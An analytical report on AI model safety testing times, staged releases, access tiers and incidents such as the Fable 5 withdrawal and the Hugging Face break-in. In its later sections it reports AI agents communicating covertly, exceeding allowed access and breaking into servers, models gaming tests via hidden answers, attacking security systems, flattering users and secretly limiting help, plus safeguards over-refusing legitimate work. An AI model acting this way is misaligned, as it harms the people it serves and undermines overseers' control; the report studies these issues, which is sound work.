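Testing periods were once much longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, and outside testers worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, says testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3 in 2025.

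A useful comparison for recent models is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most major risks and methods of evaluation. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, states that substantially new systems often need at least that long. The table counts 20 business days as four weeks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model | Share of 20 business days |
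|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 21% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 25% |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks | 75% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | under a week | under 25% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 29% |
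| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | UK AISI | "brief" | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | outside red-teamers | at least 13 days | at least 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 11–15% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is the time between its restricted release on 26 June and its broad release on 9 July. OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that outside experts, who had already begun to attack the safeguards, would continue during this preview. OpenAI had limited access at the US government's request, so the request also gave these testers more time. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of those weeks evaluating it.

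None of these testers clearly had 20 business days to work on a model before its release. The table shows no simple trend. METR's testing time grew from about a week in early 2025 to three weeks in mid-2025, then fell to two weeks, while UK AISI had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. Most of the decline from the months spent on GPT-4 had happened by late 2024. The three-day windows of 2026 may mark a further decline, but different testers had them for different purposes. The table covers only models with a published testing duration, so it may not be typical of the industry.

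The figures can also overstate how much useful time testers get. Testers often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model that the developer is still changing. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final product, but OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much a newer copy of a model might differ from an earlier one. In AISI's first evaluation, an early version completed the 32-step network attack three times in ten tries. A later version managed it six times in ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and it also completed a second network, which no earlier model had done, three times in ten. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on the first network more than a third of the time. The success on the second network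 is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

Longer windows would also require testers to work on many models at once. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, so a window of 20 business days would have opened on 1 September, before the public had GPT-6 Astra. The window for Opus 5.5 would have opened on 25 August, and the one for Fable 5.2 on 12 October. If OpenAI and Anthropic had given testers 20 business days with every model, five of their unreleased models would have been in testing on 2 September. An organisation with enough staff for one thorough evaluation at a time would have had to choose among them.

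### What testers give up when time is short

Apollo Research decided not to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, ahead of the release on 5 February. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. Declining was probably better than offering false reassurance, but Anthropic still released the model on schedule.

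More often, testers finish only part of the work. UK AISI measured several abilities that could help Astra avoid monitoring, such as how well it can control its written reasoning. UK AISI could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, and said that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis. It therefore made no claim about whether Astra would evade a monitor, which people deciding whether to trust the model most needed to know.

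Restrictions on access make short testing windows worse. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached their usage limits, so they couldn't make up for lost time by running more tests in parallel. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the company whose product they are judging, which makes it hard to insist on more time.

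A company can also deny a particular tester access before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, although UK AISI had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic had recently paused some outside hacking evaluations after an incident in one of them, which may explain the change. METR did test the public version, Fable 5.1, and its findings on AI research ability agreed with Anthropic's.

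Testing after release can't fully make up for lost testing time before it, because outsiders then usually get only the version with safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked or diverted some of their test questions. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Better safeguards make it harder for outsiders to measure the model's underlying ability, so access before release to a version without them becomes more valuable.

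### Whether automation and earlier results can make up for lost time

OpenAI argues that automation lets it do more testing in less time. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks that searched for universal jailbreaks. GPUs are the chips that run most AI models, and OpenAI counts the hours as if it had used Nvidia's A100. One such chip would need about 80 years to do this work, but 10,000 could finish it in about three days. For Astra, one part of the automated testing took an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. That estimate excludes much of the effort, and OpenAI had more efficient attack programs by then, so the lower number doesn't mean that it tested Astra less.

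The automated attacks on Astra revealed new jailbreaks that helped with building software attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. The attacking programs could also see the model's reasoning and the rules of its safeguards, which an ordinary attacker can't. But hours of computation don't measure how many of the possible attacks a search covered. A program may try millions of variations on familiar ideas and miss one that a person would think of, which is why OpenAI also employs human attackers.

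Automation helps less as the remaining human work takes up more of the schedule. If computers can do a fraction *f* of an evaluation and become *s* times faster at it, a job that took *T*₀ days now takes

*T*₀ × ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

days. Suppose an evaluation takes 28 days and computers can do three quarters of it. Making that part ten times faster reduces the total to about nine days, and no further increase in speed can bring it below seven. AI models may take over more of the human part as well, for example by reading transcripts. Testers then need to check that the models do this reliably, particularly when a model from the same developer is judging a close relative.

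Results from earlier models can save time too. Anthropic may skip its most demanding studies, such as uplift trials, for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change its conclusions. OpenAI retests new models against old jailbreaks, and outside companies that have worked on several of its launches already know its rules and safeguards. A short evaluation can therefore be more useful when it builds on earlier ones.

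This works well when the new model really is similar to the old one. To establish that, the developer depends on quick tests, which are the first to become too easy for new models. OpenAI has retired both of the tests it previously used to identify High hacking ability because its models had become too good at them. Also, if a developer compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, ten modest improvements could add up to a large change without any of them triggering a new uplift trial.

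A short test is much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Before Astra's release, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it started to strengthen its protections. A single working attack or jailbreak can show within hours that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard fails. To show that a model lacks an ability or that a safeguard will hold, testers have to try repeatedly and fail under many conditions, which takes time even with good automation.

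### The objection that testing before release comes too late

Some evaluators think the timing of the final testing window matters more than its length. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that companies have borrowed their approach to safety testing from ordinary products. A safety check before sale makes sense for a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the people who use it, but a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals while working as an agent on the company's systems.

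Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in a comment that Axios quoted that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad goals would already do damage during training or the company's own tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, which supports at least part of his argument. A four-week testing window just before the models' release would have started too late to prevent the break-in.

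METR accepts that testing models before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers, and considers it probably necessary. It proposes that developers also forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before employees use it widely, and secure its weights before building anything more powerful. Developers would also tell the public about dangerous abilities in unreleased models.

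How much this objection matters depends on where the harm comes from. If the main danger is criminals using a model to attack hospitals or banks, the number of possible attackers still jumps when access becomes broad. If the main danger is a model that acts without permission, the important date is when it first gets tools and access to the company's computers. Outside testers usually start weeks after that, even when they have plenty of time before the launch.

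Earlier access could also give testers more time without delaying release. Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release. Testers who started on the first day could have had all six weeks, 50% longer than the code of practice recommends. But they would have had to repeat some tests as the model changed, and each additional organisation with access would have added to the risk of a leak or theft. Hacking tests can themselves be dangerous, so outside testers would also need secure places to run them.

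Testers can evaluate a model's abilities and behaviour earlier, but they can't attack its classifiers until the classifiers exist. To give testers more time for those attacks, the developer has to either finish the safeguards sooner or release the model later.

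## How access is widened in stages

A staged rollout gives a developer more time to test a model without withholding it entirely. The developer can watch what the first users do and fix problems while few people can misuse the model.

### What a developer decides at each stage

The developer has to choose who gets access. It can pick organisations itself, accept only customers that a government has cleared, or take applications and verify each applicant's identity. It also has to choose which abilities those users get, and it can make the two choices separately. A bank's security team might have a model that writes attack code, while the public has the same weights behind classifiers that block such requests. Because a developer can loosen classifiers one subject at a time, the public can get help with programming months before anyone outside a small group gets help with hacking.

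What the developer learns depends on its monitoring. A check on each request will catch someone who openly asks for malware, but an attacker can split the work into requests that look harmless on their own. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. At OpenAI, one flagged answer can set off a review of the account's other conversations.

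A company can move to the next stage on a set date or when evidence meets a set condition. A date is easy to announce and keep, but access then widens regardless of what testers have found. A condition based on evidence avoids that problem, but if it is vague, a company under commercial pressure can decide that the condition has been met. Some stages have little to do with safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it initially included the model in subscription plans for only two weeks because it didn't know whether it had enough computing capacity to meet demand.

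Developers also have to consider whether they can undo a step. Even if they switch off a closed model, users will still know about any software flaws they have already found with it.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with universities that were studying the model. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full-size model in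 August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI could not reverse any step of the GPT-2 release, because it was publishing the weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) described the alternative most leading developers now use, which is to keep the weights on their own computers and let others use the model through a controlled connection. Shevlane distinguished controls on use, which limit who can do what with the model, from controls that stop users altering or reproducing it. Fable 5 has both kinds. Some of its classifiers block hacking requests, and another looks for customers collecting the model's answers to train a competing model.

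### Four limited releases and delays in 2026

| Model | Limited stage | Who had access | Stated condition for the next step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April to 9 June | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more announced on 2 June | Safeguards that reliably block dangerous outputs | 63 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | About 20 organisations | None beyond "in the coming weeks" | 13 days |
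| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September | OpenAI and selected testers | Security and safeguards suited to Critical hacking ability | 27 days |
| GLM-5.3 (weights) | August | Z.ai and vetted security partners | Two weeks of safety evaluation | About 14 days |

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received Mythos Preview at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

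The company didn't plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public. It said it could publicly release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that detected and blocked their most dangerous outputs. It said it would first test new safeguards on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would expand to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also said that it had not yet developed the "highly robust safeguards" that a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough.

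The change was less sudden than these two statements suggest. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.8, before the June expansion, it already expected to bring Mythos-class models to all its customers within weeks. It also appears to have relaxed part of its condition. On 2 June it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released on 9 June were deliberately imprecise and also diverted harmless questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic wrote that it preferred overly broad safeguards to a later release.

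Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Some test results supported that confidence. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, although those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. It also complied with none of the harmful hacking requests sent by an outside partner, some of which used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in its brief testing window. Evidence seems to have played a larger part than the calendar in ending this stage, but Anthropic had set no numerical standard in advance and judged its own results.

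The partners' main lesson was that defenders could now find flaws faster than they could confirm them, report them and get repairs to users. Many partners began using the model to write the repairs as well. The 150 newer organisations had at most a week with Mythos Preview before the public version came out, so they can't have contributed much to the decision. Anthropic did publish a lot at the start. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the system card ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling commercially.

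#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were in the preview. OpenAI's announcement says only that it had told the government which organisations were taking part, but *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first. The approved organisations could use the models through Codex and OpenAI's programming interface, but not through ChatGPT.

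If a classifier suspected misuse, OpenAI's safeguards could stop the model in the middle of an answer while a larger model checked the conversation. This might delay or block legitimate users, so the company asked for feedback to help it reduce such interruptions before the wider release.

The preview had no published pass mark. CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given a "green light" for the broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and called the testing voluntary. On the day of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but gave no details, as Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many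 changes’ during talks with U.S.*

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a test result, a repair or a political agreement ended the preview. Other developers can't learn much from it without knowing what OpenAI changed. The 13-day preview was also too short to resolve some important uncertainties. METR tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own, but the model often took shortcuts, such as finding hidden test answers. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

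#### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's main delay took place inside OpenAI, before any customer had the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after recent tests, the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. The rules required isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the weights. This pause was separate from the two-week training pause that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

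OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that Astra needed before work could resume. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The aim is to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if everyone met these targets. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

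On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. As evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before any outer classifiers were applied. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks, along with a tempting way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result may depend on the setting, since it did attack outside targets in some of UK AISI's tests.

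Astra's delay is the best documented of the four, and OpenAI tied both the pause and the restart to stated requirements. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, at the same time.

The restricted stage for customers was much shorter. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "in the coming days". A few days is enough to notice a fault that affects many customers at once, but hardly enough to investigate a subtle one. OpenAI has widened access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities far more slowly. It planned to offer them to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue, its wider tier for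 defenders. More than ten weeks later, after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, it still gave them only to customers in the stricter tier, Daybreak Red.

#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai delayed only the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the last and least reversible step. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and chose to release the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The launch page was online by 17 August, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to it in a warning about open-weight models with strong hacking skills. A two-week hold would have ended by about the end of August, and Epoch AI's October comparison counted GLM-5.3 among the open-weight models.

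Two weeks is long enough for benchmarks and a round of expert attacks. But Z.ai had fewer ways to act on bad results than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it couldn't rely on classifiers or account bans once the weights were public. It could retrain the model to weaken the dangerous ability, give software companies time to repair the flaws the model found, or not publish the weights. Retraining the model to refuse would have helped only a little, because Anthropic's testers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

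The stated condition was a period of evaluation, so time played a larger role here than in the other three cases. Even so, a short delay can be more valuable before publishing weights than before opening a closed model to the public, because the developer cannot change anything after the weights are published.

### Trusted access tiers

Staging can continue long after a model's public release, because developers reserve some abilities for verified users. OpenAI began its programme for security specialists early in 2026 and added higher levels in April. Anthropic was then admitting only about 40 organisations to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Their approaches have since become more similar, with OpenAI introducing its present Blue and Red tiers in August and Anthropic dividing its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers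 in October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Separate approval with stronger verification | Models trained for hacking, and fewer refusals on Astra |
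| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, type of work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional security testing; background checks on staff | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Detailed review with the US government | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |

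OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) tested the company's models at different access tiers with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only with Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access turns off the filters around Sol, but Sol itself still refuses requests, whereas OpenAI trained the Cyber version to refuse less.

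For this kind of request, a criminal would gain very little from a stolen Blue account but a great deal from a stolen Red one. Much of the verification therefore covers account security as well as identity. Individuals in Daybreak must sign in with a physical key. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires organisations to replace the digital keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days, and organisations in the two higher tiers must also control which networks their computers can reach. However, organisations confirm many of these measures themselves. The checks can establish that an applicant is a real security firm with qualified staff, but they cannot rule out later misuse by an employee.

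Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, which is a long wait for a company already under attack. High demand has slowed the Red Team reviews.

A different approach gives people a model's results without letting them talk to it. Since August, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product have been able to use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their software. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model to write an attack. This lets many more defenders benefit at lower risk, though a description of a flaw also helps anyone who wants to exploit it. The product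 is meant for code that customers own, but a customer could copy open-source code into their own project and scan it.

These programmes also give AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two developers now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A small firm without the right certificates may face competitors or attackers with better models.

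### How staging fails

Staging can fail when a company restricts one model but soon sells a cheaper one with similar abilities. OpenAI spent nearly four weeks strengthening Astra's protections before release. It launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after that release, with no comparable public delay, and Sol nearly matched Astra in ordinary work. How much this matters depends on how far the cheaper model falls short of the restricted one in dangerous abilities.

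Developers can reduce this problem by staging a whole family of models together. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, putting the small, cheap Luna through the same preview as Sol. All three sizes had a classifier that scanned conversations for dangerous requests, but only Sol and Terra had a second one that monitored the model's internal activity. Developers can also tie restrictions to a model's level of ability instead of its product line. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol they get the standard safeguards, as they do on Astra.

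A competitor can also make a restriction pointless by releasing a similar model. In OpenAI's June tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, with safeguards, 93 days after Project Glasswing began. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, slightly before the six-month mark.

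If a developer plans to restrict a capability for *a* months and an unprotected equivalent appears after *b* months, defenders have a head start of only

min(*a*, *b*)

months. Once the unprotected version is out, continuing to restrict the original mostly affects people who would have followed the rules. This also makes it costly for one company to wait alone. In August, while OpenAI was delaying Astra, Anthropic said its own safeguards meant that it didn't need to pause its most capable models.

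The approved users may also be too few to reveal a problem. If a fault affected one organisation in 200 and developers chose their partners at random, the chance that at least one partner would encounter it is about 10% with the 20 organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview and 63% with 200. The real chance may be lower because developers choose companies they trust, which have little reason to attempt a jailbreak and whose skilled staff use the model for professional work. The GPT-5.6 preview also left out ChatGPT, where most of the public would use the model.

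Mythos Preview's partners were even less like the public, since Anthropic allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Their experience couldn't show how Fable 5's classifiers would treat a biology student or a determined criminal. Wider access to Fable 5 immediately exposed one problem. At launch, Anthropic had the model give weaker help to people building advanced AI systems, without telling them. *Behold Mythos!* reports that developers and researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic quickly changed the system so that users would know when it was limiting its help.

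A developer could add a stage between the approved partners and the public by giving the finished product, with all its safeguards, to a random sample of ordinary accounts. With 10,000 users in the sample, the developer would have a 63% chance of seeing a problem that affects one person in 10,000. The sample might include a few criminals, but the developer would have far fewer accounts to watch than after a full release and could still switch the model off.

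## What is learned from incidents after release, and how quickly

A general release gives a developer far more evidence about a model than any preview can, because millions of people use it in ways that no tester planned. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures are found only through such use, even after extensive testing. But learning from a failure takes several steps, and each adds a delay. Someone has to notice the failure and report it to people who can respond, engineers have to find the cause and deploy a fix, and other developers and anyone affected need to hear about it. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, the first notice outside the company came between a few days and more than three months after the failure.

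### How many sessions it takes to find a rare failure

A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the same calculation as for the 1,000-hour search for jailbreaks in Fable 5.

To rule out a failure that occurs once in a million sessions, a developer needs 3 million sessions without that failure. A preview with 100,000 sessions a day would take 30 days to reach that number, while public use at 100 million sessions a day would reach it in about 43 minutes. If the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview had 100,000 sessions a day, it could have ruled out only failures more common than about one in 430,000 sessions.

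The same volume that reveals a failure quickly also repeats it quickly. Suppose a fault occurs with probability *p* in each session, a model has *V* sessions a day and engineers need *R* days to fix the fault after someone first recognises it. During those days, the fault occurs about

*p* × *V* × *R*

times. For a one-in-a-million fault that takes 30 days to fix, that means three occurrences at 100,000 sessions a day and 3,000 at 100 million. With few users, most of the delay comes from waiting for the failure to appear. With many users, it appears almost at once, and nearly all of the harm happens while engineers work on the fix. A price cut that doubles the use of a model therefore doubles the harm from a slow repair, even though the model hasn't changed.

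The rule assumes that sessions are independent, that the failure rate stays constant and that the people in the sample behave like the public. Approved partners don't behave like the public, and jailbreaks aren't random, because attackers look for them and share what works. Above all, the rule assumes that someone recognises every failure. No number of sessions is enough if nobody does, and if reviewers recognise only one failure in ten, the developer needs 30 million sessions instead of 3 million, which would take 300 days in the preview and about seven hours after a broad release.

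In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after users complained publicly.

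*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which OpenAI also named as part of the cause. If users reward flattery, their approval can both cause it and hide it from anyone who measures quality by approval. The essay argues that GPT-4o contributed to delusions and suicides after the withdrawal. If that is right, OpenAI removed the most obvious part of the problem in three days but left a more serious part in place.

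Sheahan describes speeding up detection by having a reasoning model examine users' responses for signs of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. This should work well when users object to what a model has done, but probably less well for flattery.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

After the restricted stage, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials about the problem on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

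On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Under the controls, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

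The worldwide withdrawal came about a day after Amazon's first call. Working out how serious the problem was took much longer, and the two sides never fully agreed.

The government treated the bypass as a threat to national security. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, cites a Reuters report that the letter warned of misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the bypass had led to the controls. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and that the company had never refused to fix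 anything.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The bypass had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code. It concluded that the bypass had worked only on requests within the classifiers' safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution.

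The outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of the bypass itself. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also concluded that the abilities in the report were not cutting-edge. But according to CyberScoop, the report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to Fable 5's more dangerous abilities were imminent. A minor bypass is weak evidence that a major one exists, though on 12 June nobody could rule one out.

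Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government approved returning Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 22 days after its launch.

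Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier interrupted harmless programming work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days about tighter limits on coding and refusals of basic biology questions. A developer in a hurry can block a broad group of requests within weeks, but needs longer to learn which of them are safe to allow again.

Much of the dispute arose because the two sides had no shared measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

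- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first point. A scale like this could shorten future arguments if the government can see the same test results as the company.

### When the developer is the last to notice

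Outsiders noticed the problems with GPT-4o and Fable 5 within days. Failures during a company's internal training and testing can go unnoticed for much longer because there may be no user to complain. The Hugging Face break-in began during tests inside OpenAI, and the company later published an unusually full record of the dates.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign came on 12 May, when an AI agent left a message for other agents in a shared internal system. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using this message board and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who handled the next stage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

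By 4 July, the agents had overloaded the shared system and caused an outage. The security team closed the weaknesses it found and rebuilt the system by 8 July, which happened to delete the messages. The agents set up a new message board the same day. The repair didn't last because the team hadn't understood why the outage happened.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face noticed within days and told the public on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), although it didn't yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, linked it to the break-in on 20 July, and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. OpenAI's security staff took 68 days from the first sign to realise that something was seriously wrong, by which time Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in. The full technical report followed on 26 August,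 46 days after the break-in.

OpenAI could have shortened this delay by monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests, as it already did in many of its training runs. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors knowing exactly what had gone wrong, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar failure. The method also depends on models writing down what they intend to do. Fortune (2026) notes that, in OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

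Safeguards on other companies' models held up Hugging Face's investigation. The company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

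### The Medicare breach

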